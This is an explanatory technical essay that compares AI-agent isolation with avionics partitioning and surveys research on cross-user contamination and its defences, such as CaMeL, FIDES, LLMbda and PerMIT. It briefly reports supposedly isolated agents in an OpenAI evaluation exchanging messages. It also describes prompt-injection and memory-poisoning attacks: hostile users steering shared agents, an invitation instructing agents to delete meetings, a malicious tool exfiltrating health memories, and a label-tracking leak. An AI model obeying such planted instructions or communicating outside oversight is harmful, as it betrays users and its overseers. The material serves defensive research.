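*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the parts of an agent with those of an operating system. The harness corresponds to the kernel, because it carries out or refuses each request. Tools correspond to system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. The context window corresponds to memory, and saved files to disk storage. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, so the harness should stay secure whatever the model outputs. Krodel and Romanski recommended a similar assumption about avionics partitions.

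The comparison works less well for the context window. An MMU can check the address of every memory access, but a language model normally computes each word of its output from the whole context window. There is therefore no separate access to one user's text that the harness could block. Once two users' text is in the same window, either user's text can affect the answer the other receives.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research by five boundaries where isolation can fail. These lie between the agent and its users, its tools, the actions it executes, other agents, and its environment. This classification helps trace where a failure began, but a partitioning analyst must also consider resources that lie on none of these boundaries, such as the model server. The table lists the main ones.

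| Shared resource | Nearest avionics counterpart | How one agent or user could harm another |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Writable memory | A saved record changes a later user's answer |
| Context window | Writable memory without an MMU | One user's text changes what the agent does for another |
| Model call | One program computing outputs for two functions | Bad input about one agent changes another's action |
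| Tools, files and credentials | Input/output devices | An agent uses shared access to read or change another user's data |
| Message channel | Ports and buses | Excess messages crowd out useful ones |
| Passed key-value cache | Message in shared memory | Altered intermediate results spoil the receiver's answer |
| Model server | Processor and its cache | Other users' load delays or changes an answer |
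| Rate limit | Processor time | One agent uses up the allowance for all |

### Records that another user left behind

Contamination without an attacker is the closest match to an avionics fault. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents that serve several users and keep records of earlier exchanges.

In the paper's introductory example, user A asks an agent to count last year's patients. The agent takes "last year" to mean the previous calendar year and correctly answers 0. User B asks the same question but specifies the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The harness saves B's exchange. User C then asks the question in A's words and also gets 2, which is wrong. None of the users made a mistake, and C can't tell that the number depends on B's definition.

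Yang and colleagues described such an agent with three operations:

1. **Write.** After each exchange, the harness updates the shared state: S⁺ = W(S, exchange).
2. **Read.** When a new request x arrives, the harness selects part of the state for the context window: z = R(S, x).
3. **Respond.** The model produces an answer and any tool calls from the request and the selected state: f(x, z).

To test for contamination, they ran a later user's request with and without the earlier user's exchange in the state:

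f(x, R(S, x)) compared with f(x, R(S⁺, x))

They counted a change as contamination if the added record caused it and it harmed the later user's task. This is like comparing how a display runs with its neighbour absent and then present. However, the test forbids only harmful changes, whereas noninterference forbids any change, so the test is closer to safe protection than to strict protection. Forbidding all changes would make little sense here, because people build shared memory so that one user's work can help another.

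The researchers tested two agents, both using the model GPT-4o. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. Its memory store holds earlier questions with the code that answered them, and the harness retrieves the ones most similar to the new question as examples. They ran it on two sets of patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second agent worked in a simulated workspace on Slack, a messaging service, and had the full history of all users' conversations in its context window.

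They wrote 34 conventions by hand, each reasonable for the user who introduced it, in three groups:

- **Semantic** conventions change what a term means. One user wanted bacterial cultures counted as laboratory tests, and a later user's list of the most frequent tests then included them.
- **Transformation** conventions change how the agent presents or processes a result. One user wanted visit counts reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needed a number got "nonzero" instead of 1.
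- **Procedural** conventions change how the agent does the work. One user wanted each patient counted once, and a later ranking of the most frequent procedures left out repeat procedures.

The table shows the percentage of later runs that were contaminated, first with the raw records and then after the sanitising described below.

| Convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
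| Transformation | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Procedural | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
| All | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

With raw records, the overall rates were between 57 and 71 per cent. On eICU, 98 per cent of the failures were wrong answers, which the user could detect only by checking them independently. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41 per cent of the failures, which at least showed the user that something had gone wrong. These agents have no mechanism to catch an unsuitable record the way an MMU catches a forbidden write.

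### Why cleaning the records only partly worked

Yang and colleagues tried sanitising each exchange before the harness saved it. A separate call to GPT-4o rewrote the exchange to keep the general task and remove the user's own preferences. If GPT-4o could not separate the two, the harness saved nothing.

The rewriting nearly eliminated contamination on Slack, where the shared state was conversation. It worked less well for EHRAgent because it removed a convention from the text of a record but often left it in the database code, which the agent then copied for the next user.

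In one case, a user asked for the size of the change in a patient's respiration between the first and last measurements, regardless of whether it rose or fell. The agent saved code that subtracted the lowest of all the measurements from the highest. Sanitising removed the user's preference from the question but did not change the code, so a later user who asked for the signed change got 26 instead of −1. The code was wrong for the first user too, because it compared the highest and lowest measurements rather than the first and last. The later user therefore inherited both a preference and a bug, much as an application might inherit an error from a shared library.

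A rounding rule may be a single function call, which a tool could find and remove. Procedural conventions are harder to remove because they can affect every step of a query. Transformation conventions survived more often on MIMIC-III than on eICU. The researchers suggested this was because MIMIC-III has a more complicated database, so the agent relied more on old code than on writing its own.

The rates estimate how often an unsuitable record spoils an answer once the harness has retrieved it, not how often contamination would happen in an ordinary office. Retrieval of the unsuitable record was expected, because the researchers designed each earlier request to resemble the later one and the harness retrieved four of the store's five records. They also used only later tasks that the agent completed correctly without the unsuitable record. If the harness retrieved such a record for only one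 request in 50, a 60 per cent rate would mean that 1.2 per cent of all answers were spoiled.

Another weakness of the Slack figure is that GPT-4o judged whether the agent's behaviour reflected the earlier convention, which is not quite the same as whether it caused harm. For example, one convention made the agent add a suggested action to the end of a summary, which some users might not mind.

GPT-4o is also an old model, but other models are susceptible too. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports contamination in all 20 models tested, at rates between 20 and 100 per cent. The models ranged in size from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. They tended to correct false facts that conflicted with their training, but preferences and instructions persisted through all ten turns of a conversation. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, whose conventions were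 mostly preferences and instructions. A model may have learned in training that a stated fact is false, but it has no similar way to learn that a rounding rule belonged to somebody else.

### Several users in one context window

A shared conversation can cause interference even when nobody introduces an unusual convention. In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a test environment in which an agent handles several groups of users at once. Each group sees only its own messages, but the agent's context window contains every group's messages and the results of all the agent's tool calls.

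They first ran the agent with GPT-4.1 and no hostile users, on one to five tasks at a time. The success rate per task was stable or slightly better with a few tasks, then fell as the number increased. With a few tasks, the agent made fewer tool calls per task because it could reuse information it had already looked up for another group. With five, it made extra calls, which the researchers attributed to confusion between tasks. The success rates varied by no more than about ten percentage points, so the interference was much milder than the contamination that Yang and colleagues measured. Still, results from testing an agent on one task at a time do not apply when it handles five.

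The effect was much larger when one user was hostile. After that user sent ordinary-looking messages, the agent later took a harmful action while serving someone else in 84.9 per cent of tests with Claude Sonnet 4, 69.4 per cent with GPT-4.1, 51.0 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini and 18.8 per cent with GPT-4.1-nano. A filter on incoming messages reduced these rates, but only to 56.3 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 43.3 per cent for GPT-4.1. The smallest model's low rate is not good evidence of isolation, because a model that often fails to carry out instructions will also fail to carry out harmful ones.

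The effects also lasted after the attacker stopped sending messages. When the agent was handling five other tasks, most successful attacks affected at least four of them. Patlan and colleagues reproduced the problem in two available products, Continua and ElizaOS, using only accounts they controlled. Continua put the attacker's link into another user's reminder, and ElizaOS transferred cryptocurrency to the wrong account.

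They traced the problem to how developers train models. A model learns to distinguish the developer's instructions from a user's, but not one user's from another's. Standard attacks, which hid instructions in documents or tool results, succeeded against the same models at most 3.8 per cent of the time. Training a model to ignore instructions in data does not help when the instruction comes from a legitimate user, whom the agent is supposed to obey. The same weakness can cause accidents. If one colleague asks for all reminders to go out a day early, the agent may change everyone's reminders.

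As a first remedy, the researchers used a small model to sort messages into task groups, and gave the agent only the history of the group it was serving. None of the attacks then succeeded across groups, although a user could still affect others in the same group. Sorting mistakes sometimes deprived the agent of information it needed. The agent's success rate fell from 81.3 to 66.7 per cent on Slack tasks and from 46.7 to 44.1 per cent on airline bookings, but rose from 72.0 to 75.1 per cent on office tasks.

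### Several agents in one model call

Some systems use a single model call to decide what several agents do next. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested such a system with simulated kitchen robots. One call to GPT-4o-mini received every robot's observations and returned an action for each. The researchers put a harmful instruction into the observations of one robot, Alice, and checked whether its teammate Bob, whose observations were clean, then did something harmful, such as breaking a mug.

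Bob did so in three of five runs with the shared call, and in none of five when each robot had its own call. If separating the calls made no difference, all three affected runs would fall in the shared group by chance about one time in 12. These samples are too small to give a reliable rate, but Bob was also affected in all five earlier runs with the shared call, and together the results are hard to explain by chance. In a team of three with separate calls, neither of Alice's teammates did anything harmful in five runs.

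Separating the calls protected Bob but did not stop Alice from following the harmful instruction, just as avionics partitioning protects other applications from a faulty one without repairing it. When the researchers gave both robots the instruction, Bob followed it in every run, whether the calls were shared or separate.

With the shared call, a harmful instruction in Alice's observations could affect Bob, but one in Bob's observations never affected Alice, whose observations came first in the context window. Nagaraja and colleagues attributed this to the model choosing Alice's action before it reached the text about Bob. This is doubtful, because a language model processes its whole context window before producing any output. The model may have tended to give the extra work to the later robot. When both robots had the instruction, Bob took an average of 7.2 harmful actions and Alice 2.4.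 Until the cause is known, designers should not rely on the order of the text as protection.

With separate calls, the robots still shared a planner and memory. In three of the five runs, the planner put harmful subtasks on Bob's list, but Bob ignored them. The researchers then tried other wordings and found one that spread through the shared memory. It reached that memory in all five runs and changed the reasons Bob gave for its actions in four. In one run, it led Bob to do something harmful after Bob had finished its assigned task. As with cache partitioning on multicore processors, interference can continue through one shared resource after another is removed.

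Longer chains of agents may make the problem worse. According to *Persistent Semantic Entities*, contamination increased threefold as it passed through several agents in sequence.

### Tools, files and credentials

Ordinary operating systems keep programs apart even when a user runs them one after another. Each program has its own memory and passes results to the next only through an explicit channel. Pirch and colleagues looked for similar separation in OpenClaw and the related projects IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, four open-source agents that can work with a user's files, email and calendar. They found no deliberate policy for isolating tasks in any of them. Every tool's output went into the same context window, where it could affect what the next tool did. The only separation happened by accident, when the harness summarised a long context and dropped some of the details.

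The researchers then attacked each agent, mostly in its recommended default configuration, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. "Skills" are add-ons that contain instructions and sometimes programs. A dash means the test did not apply.

| Effect of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user obtains another user's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
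| One user changes another user's data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One skill reads another skill's private log | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| A skill writes directly to the agent's memory | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| One user lists the other users' accounts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent sends messages to people it should not contact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These results show what is possible but don't measure how often it happens. The choice of model also made some difference. The main tests used a Qwen model, and in repeat tests on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, the attempt to obtain another user's data did not succeed within the researchers' budget. But the harness should prevent such access whichever model it runs.

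DO-178C's contamination clause would not cover the first row of the table, because it does not forbid one partition from reading another's data. This matters little for an altitude display, but a lot for an agent that handles several people's email.

NemoClaw shows why the location of a barrier matters. It runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits access to the computer. The sandbox stopped attempts to overwrite the agent's core files and to steal stored credentials. It did not stop one user from reading or changing another's data, because both users were inside it, like two aircraft functions in one partition.

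In all four agents, the code that controls file access had the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text. The agents had no equivalent of the switch from user mode to supervisor mode in avionics. Developers had also written some security rules as instructions to the model. These rules work only if the model follows them, and later text in the context window can override them.

Shared credentials create a similar problem outside the agent. Suppose a company runs a connector, a program that lets its customers' agents use a project database, and it logs in with one account for all customers. The database cannot distinguish one customer's requests from another's, so only the connector keeps their data apart. If the connector saves the answer to "list my open projects" and reuses it for the next customer who sends the same request, it reveals the first customer's projects, even though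 both agents worked correctly. The connector plays the role of an avionics managing partition, so it needs similarly strong evidence that it keeps customers' data apart.

### Messages and passed caches

Agents that exchange messages can also interfere with each other by sending too many. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents cooperated through a group channel that delivered every message to everyone in the same order. With one of the two models tested, this worked about as well as earlier arrangements or better, but with the other it tended to work worse, especially in larger groups. The channel controlled the order of delivery, but not when each agent wrote its reply. By default, every agent tried to answer every message, so the number of messages grew rapidly and agents replied to outdated information. One agent, playing a professor, repeatedly asked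 when a teaching assistant was available after the assistant had already answered.

Each of these agents followed a reasonable rule, and together they filled the channel. None was broken, unlike a "babbling idiot" node on an aircraft bus. Limiting how often each agent may send would reduce the volume, but the agents would still need rules about who should answer whom.

An inventory based on the intended channels may also be incomplete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages.

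Some systems let agents send each other their key-value caches as well as text. A model's key-value cache stores intermediate results from processing its context window, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. An agent that receives this cache with a short written message can use what the sender's model computed from its evidence, including details that the message omits.

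A harmless-looking message can therefore accompany a cache that spoils the receiver's answer. A display can reject an impossible altitude, but there is no comparable check for a key-value cache, which is a large set of numbers with no obvious meaning. Brito and Baquero tried flagging caches whose numbers were unusually large. According to *KVMARK* (2026), which proposes another method, this caught none of 65 caches that attackers had altered while keeping the numbers at a normal size.

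Brito and Baquero had better results with a code that the sender computes from the cache and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and rejects the cache if the codes don't match. This method accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered in transit. It cannot detect a bad cache from a compromised sender, because that sender can compute a valid code for it.

### The model server

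Even users who share no text, memory or tools may affect each other through the model server. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and can slightly change the numbers the model computes.

The reason is that computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. *Notes & Learnings* (2025) illustrates this with the sum of 1230, 23.4 and 23.4, keeping four digits at each step. Adding from left to right gives 1253 and then 1276. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8 and then 1277.

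*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, explains that many of the routines that run a model are not "batch-invariant". Such a routine gives the same result whenever the same batch is repeated, but it may give a slightly different result for one request if the batch size changes. One cause is that the routine divides up its additions differently for large and small batches.

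Most of these differences are too small to matter. But a model scores the possible next words, and if "check" scores 0.4001 and "delete" scores 0.4000, a tiny change can reverse their order. The different word then becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer, which may diverge as well.

Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines concluded in 2025 that varying load, and therefore varying batch size, is the main reason nearly all model servers give inconsistent outputs, according to the blog entry *11th September 2025*. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that in one of their tests, 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different answers. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged.

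No text passes from one user to another in this process. According to a passage quoted in *defeating nondeterminism in llm inference*, a discussion on the website Tildes, an answer depends on other users' requests, but not because information leaks between them. The effect still violates strict protection, because an agent's output may change when the agents hosted alongside it are removed. Cache interference on a single-core avionics computer, by contrast, can delay the altitude shown on the display but not change it.

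This variation is usually harmless when it changes the wording of a summary, but may not be when it changes a tool call. It also complicates comparisons like the one Yang and colleagues made, because an answer may change between two runs for reasons unrelated to the added record. However, it cannot explain most of their result on Slack, because sanitising reduced contamination there to 6 per cent and would not have removed random variation in the server.

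Load also affects when an answer arrives. Operators of model servers commonly set a rate limit, the maximum number of requests an account can make in a given period. Agents that use the same account share this limit, much as avionics applications share processor time, and one agent can use it up.

Suppose 20 agents share an account that allows 600 requests a minute, an average of 30 each. One agent's tool stops working, and its harness retries in a loop, sending 500 requests a minute. That leaves 100 for the other 19 agents, or about five each. Their software is working correctly, but if each normally needs all 30 of its requests, their tasks take about six times as long. If they also retry every rejected request, the congestion gets worse.

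The harness can prevent this by giving each agent a quota of 30 requests a minute. The quota protects the other agents' share but does not guarantee when the server will answer, a weakness quotas also have on an aircraft processor. Counting requests is also a crude measure, because a request with a very long context takes much more server time than a short one. An operator who needed predictable timing would also have to limit the amount of text and reserve server capacity for the agents whose deadlines matter.

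## What isolation can be guaranteed for agents

A harness can isolate agents from each other if each has its own context window, memory store and credentials, much as a kernel isolates partitions. Inside one context window, no comparable barrier separates one user's text from another's while the model computes its answer. Designers therefore try to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions, or to limit what that model's output can do. Some of these designs have machine-checked proofs, but the proofs cover the harness and not the model. Strict enforcement can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, by roughly half in one set of tests.

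### Separate windows

Suppose Ana and Ben each have an agent on the same harness. When Ana's agent requests saved records, the harness adds Ana's identifier to the database query. The model's output cannot change that identifier, so the agent gets only Ana's records even if a hostile document causes the model to request Ben's. The harness sets the identifier much as a kernel loads the right MMU table before a partition runs. Because the harness is ordinary software, engineers can review it, test it with forbidden requests or prove theorems about it, and the results hold for any output the model might produce.

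The separation has to cover every shared resource, including tools. Pirch and colleagues point out that an add-on that can change where the computer looks for programs can replace a trusted tool with its own version. Every agent that calls the tool then runs the replacement. They recommend that the harness fix the set of tools in advance and check the arguments of each call. They also propose giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, and each user a separate session history and workspace.

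In 2024, Yuhao Wu and colleagues built IsolateGPT, a system that runs each third-party application separately, with its own model instance and memory. A central hub sends the user's request to the right application and, with the user's permission, passes messages between applications in a fixed format. The developers reported a performance overhead of less than 30 per cent for three-quarters of their test queries. A faulty email application in such a system cannot overwrite a travel application's memory, but it can still send that application a misleading message.

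### One shared window, and training models to rank instructions

The harness takes no part in the model's calculation, but an engineer with access to the model's internals could exclude Ben's text from the calculation of Ana's answer. This would have the same effect as giving Ana a context window without Ben's text.

The main alternative is to train the model to treat some text as more authoritative than other text. In 2024, OpenAI researchers called this an "instruction hierarchy". They trained a model on examples with conflicting instructions so that it would follow the developer's over the user's, and the user's over any in documents or tool results. The purpose is to resist prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in text it was only supposed to read.

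Such training can work well for the ranks it covers. In the *MURMUR* experiments, models rarely obeyed instructions hidden in documents or tool results, but one user's messages often changed what the agent did for another. Ana and Ben have the same rank, so a ranking gives the model no reason to favor either.

A developer could label each passage with its author and train the model to apply Ana's instructions only to Ana's tasks. This would probably reduce interference, but it could not guarantee isolation, because a model that ignores one wording of an instruction may follow another. Jing and colleagues describe automated searches for wordings that work, and attacks that steer a model gradually over many turns. They conclude that many systems look safer in single-question tests than they are in realistic sessions.

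Models also differ a lot in how well they resist planted instructions. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory that takes effect in a later session. With one common type of memory and no defence, the attack succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts against Kimi K2.5, 20 per cent against GPT-5.4, 10 per cent against GLM-5 and none against Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates reflect all of each model's training, not only how it ranks instructions.

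The attack rate of zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is encouraging, but every rate in the results is a multiple of 5 per cent, which suggests that each was measured over about 20 attempts. If so, the model's true rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An operator who relies on training would also have to measure the rate again for each new model.

### A planner that never reads untrusted data

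In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a structural defence called the dual-model pattern. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes its two parts: a privileged model that plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, and a quarantined model that reads this data and returns values but cannot call tools. The privileged model refers to those values by name, so it can have the harness send "the summary" to "the address" without reading either.

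This stops a hidden instruction from adding a step to the plan, but the instruction can still corrupt a value that the plan uses. Suppose Ana asks her agent to send a report to the address in Ben's last email. Hidden text in the email could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The agent would then follow Ana's plan but send the report to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a defence against this. The privileged model writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the sources of the arguments against a policy. The policy for sending reports might reject any address that came from an email unless the user confirms it.

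Garby and colleagues found that the tracking has gaps. Suppose a program may not reveal whether an account balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email directly if the balance is high. But the program can instead use two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, that both start as true and public:

| Step | Balance above threshold | Balance below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is high, set *tmp* to false | *tmp* is false and secret | Skipped: *tmp* is true and public |
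| If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false | Skipped: *rich* is true and public | *rich* is false and public |
| If *rich* is true, send an email | Email sent | No email |

The interpreter marks a variable as secret only when it carries out an assignment that depends on a secret. When the balance is high, the program skips the second assignment, so *rich* stays marked as public even though its value reveals the secret. Researchers have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

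A second gap is in the code around the interpreter. If the policy blocks a program, an ordinary Python loop that does no tracking lets the model try again. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret. One fact matters little, but an attacker who can repeat the attempt with a different threshold each time could find a balance between 0 and 9,999 in 14 attempts.

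### Labels on a shared calendar

FIDES, which Manuel Costa and colleagues published in 2025, also tracks data with labels. Each value has one label for how far the agent can trust it and another for who may read it. A new value inherits the restrictions of everything used to produce it, and the harness checks the labels before a tool call. FIDES can also hide a tool's output from the planning model, or let a quarantined model answer a question about that output in a restricted format.

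In a hypothetical example, Ana's and Ben's agents share a calendar tool. The harness uses three tags: A for Ana's private data, B for Ben's private data, and U for anything an outsider may have influenced. Under the policy, text tagged B may not enter the context window of Ana's agent, and that agent may not delete a meeting if the request is tagged U.

Ben has a dentist's appointment on Thursday, tagged B. An outsider has also sent him an invitation, tagged B and U, with an instruction in its description for any agent that reads it to delete Ana's meetings. Ana asks her agent to find an hour when she and Ben are both free.

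1. The agent asks the tool for Ben's appointments. The result is tagged B and U, so the harness keeps it out of Ana's window.
2. The agent asks only for Ben's free hours. The tool calculates these from the same appointments, so the result has the same tags, and the harness blocks it too.
3. To make scheduling possible, the developers write and review a function that removes the tags from one narrow result, eight yes-or-no values for the eight working hours.
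4. The agent receives the eight values, finds that 11:00 is free for both users, and books the meeting.

The labels protected Ben's appointments and kept the outsider's instruction away from Ana's agent, but the agent couldn't do anything useful until somebody approved an exception. The exception reveals up to eight bits a day about Ben's diary. It also gives the outsider some influence, because each false invitation makes another hour look busy.

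Suppose Ana next asks her agent to read out an outsider's invitation in her own calendar and then delete her 16:00 meeting. The invitation is tagged A and U, so it may enter her window. Every later model output then depends on untrusted text, so it is also tagged U. The harness therefore refuses to delete the meeting, although Ana asked for it. To avoid this, the harness can have a quarantined model read the invitation in a separate window.

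Costa and colleagues proved noninterference for one agent loop that can use any tools. According to Garby and colleagues, the guarantee about secrets is weaker and does not cover secrets that affect which steps a program takes, as in the bank balance example. FIDES also has an option to let values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, pass a check that would otherwise block them, although its developers left this off in their evaluation. If such a value gets through, a reviewer cannot easily tell whether it was an intended exception or a leak.

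### A theorem about every program in a language

Garby and colleagues built the labels into the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language they designed for agents. A program can send text to a model, receive the reply, run the reply as code, copy a conversation temporarily, and clear it. The conversation carries the labels of all the messages in it, and so does anything the model produces from it. To read an untrusted email without tainting its main conversation, a program can copy the conversation, clear the copy and read the email there. Developers can therefore write and change the dual-model pattern as a program instead of having it fixed in the harness.

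The main theorem applies to every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. It concerns an observer who may see only values with certain labels. If a program is started twice with inputs that differ only in values hidden from the observer, the theorem limits how much the observer's results can differ. In the calendar example, the observer could be Ana, and the hidden values could be Ben's private appointments.

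A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so comparing two single runs would prove little. The theorem compares the probabilities of all possible results. If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

But runs may not finish, because the harness stops a program that is about to break a label rule, and whether this happens can depend on a secret. The theorem permits that leak, as most such guarantees do, so Garby and colleagues call the theorem termination-insensitive. They require the two sets of probabilities to be compatible, meaning that a third set, totalling at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as either of the originals.

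Suppose Ana's agent replies "yes" or "no", or stops without a reply:

| Ben's appointments | Yes | No | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second version | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Larger of the two | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

The larger values add up to 0.9, so the two versions are compatible. The probabilities could become equal if some of the runs that stopped had finished. If the first version gave 0.9 and 0.1 and the second gave the reverse, the larger values would add up to 1.8 and the program would violate the theorem. Garby and colleagues also proved that the difference between the two distributions is at most the average probability of stopping. Here the difference is 0.1 and the average is 0.2.

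The proof of the theorem uses an artificial way of running programs that skips a calculation once its label is one the observer may not see. This gives the same probabilities for both inputs, because it never uses the part that differs. It also gives each result at least as much probability as a real run does, because it skips calculations that might have stopped. Its probabilities are therefore the third set that compatibility requires. The proof assistant Lean checked the argument, and the program it checked is also the one that calls the model. This removes the usual gap between a proved design and the code that people run.

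The theorem holds even if the model is dishonest, incompetent or badly trained, as long as the probability of each reply depends only on the conversation. The result connecting the theorem to the running program also assumes that separate replies are independent. Shared model servers may not satisfy these assumptions. For example, if Ben's requests change the batch size and so alter a reply to Ana, the theorem doesn't cover the effect. The theorem also covers only data sources inside the program, so the tools in the tests were simulations written in the same language. Garby and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

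### Exceptions and their cost

An agent that followed the labels without exception could never pay a bill that arrived by email. The language therefore has an "endorse" command, which marks an untrusted value as trusted. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of several fixed categories, and the program endorses the category. With four categories, an attacker can pass on at most two bits and cannot insert an instruction. A second theorem guarantees that endorsing untrusted data never weakens the protection of secrets.

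Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in the language and tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. The privileged model tries out its plan on artificial data before running it on the user's account. This avoids the problem with CaMeL's retry loop, because any errors the model learns from come from the artificial data.

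The researchers tried nine attacks on each of 16 tasks and ran every combination three times. They ran CaMeL both with and without its policy checks. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool that a sensible plan would never include. The last column counts only finished runs from the remaining combinations, where the plan could have let the attack succeed.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks resisted |
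|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 139 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 134 of 134 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 141 of 141 |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error on the completion rates are about 20 percentage points or more, so the differences between Randori and CaMeL with its checks off mean little. Turning on CaMeL's checks roughly halved the number of completed tasks with both models. Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss for TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Jiang and colleagues cite a result from AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, in which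 CaMeL completed none of them.

The measured benefit of the checks is small by comparison. With the checks off, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs of all kinds, and with them on, none did in 588. These numbers alone don't justify the checks, but the benchmark has a fixed list of attacks, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones. The reason to prefer a proved design is that it also covers attacks nobody has thought of, just as analysing memory tables covers addresses that sampling would miss.

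Attacks succeeded in two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had changed the file. The agent had endorsed the file's contents, which the task required. Without endorsement, the harness blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked payment of a legitimate bill.

### Theorems about memory

PerMIT applies the same ideas to saved memories. A protected model plans and acts, and a quarantined reader with no tools searches the memory store. The protected model receives text that the user typed, but it receives only a handle, a reference that does not reveal the content, for anything from a webpage, file or tool. Before the model can use that content, a confirmation gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model approves or rejects the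 use.

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems for a single user's memory, and Lean checked their core:

- **Action integrity:** every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that somebody approved at the gate, character for character, for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity:** take two runs with the same user input, the same random choices and different untrusted memories. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the protected model does the same things in both.

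The second theorem is a form of noninterference with one permitted channel, the display. In symbols, with D for everything displayed and decided in a run, and B for the protected model's behaviour:

D(run 1) = D(run 2) implies B(run 1) = B(run 2)

Like the theorem about LLMbda, this one places no conditions on how the model reasons. It requires the harness to label sources correctly, display stored records faithfully and never alter them. Fixing the random choices avoids the need to compare probabilities, but the theorem then describes an idealised pair of runs that nobody could reproduce on a shared server.

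Approval lets an agent use a value with a particular tool, but doesn't limit the purpose. If Ana approves a supplier's address for the email tool, the agent can later send something else to that address without asking again. Approval also doesn't mean that a value is correct. The 12-month patient count that misled a later user in the study of contamination was an accurate answer to an earlier question, so a careful reviewer might well have approved it.

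On Trojan Hippo, no attack succeeded when a language model operated the gate. When the gate approved everything, 0 to 10 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The effect on usefulness also varied. Jiang and colleagues scored seven abilities that depend on memory and combined the scores in a way that penalises weak ones. GPT-5.4 scored 99 with an undefended memory and 79 when it also operated PerMIT's gate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 82 to 90. The rise is probably because PerMIT also uses a more capable program to search the memory. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 89 to 50 when a small, cheap model operated the gate.

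PerMIT can also share memories between users. Once enough people have approved an entry for a tool, others can use it without a new confirmation. In a simulation with 120 users, this cut the number of approvals each user had to give by 38 per cent. The risk calculation depends on how often reviewers make the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues found that correlated errors raise the risk, and recommend using different models and people as reviewers. Correlated errors were also the weak point in Butler and Finelli's argument about separately written programs. Sharing also brings back contamination, because a record that suits the first ten users can be wrong for the eleventh.

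### Memories that products scope by user

Commercial products isolate memories more simply. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to a user's account. Mem0, a memory service for agents, keeps all users' records in the same physical database but attaches identifiers for the user, agent, session and application, so a search with one user's identifier never returns another user's records.

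This stops Ana from asking for Ben's memories, but it does not control where Ben's memories go after they enter his own agent's window. If Ben asks his agent to book a medical appointment, the agent may include his health conditions in the request to the booking tool. Gao and colleagues showed that a malicious tool can exploit this. Its first reply contains an instruction to call the tool again with the contents of the conversation. Each later reply contains only a topic, such as "diabetes", and the harness automatically retrieves memories on that topic, which the agent then sends to the tool.

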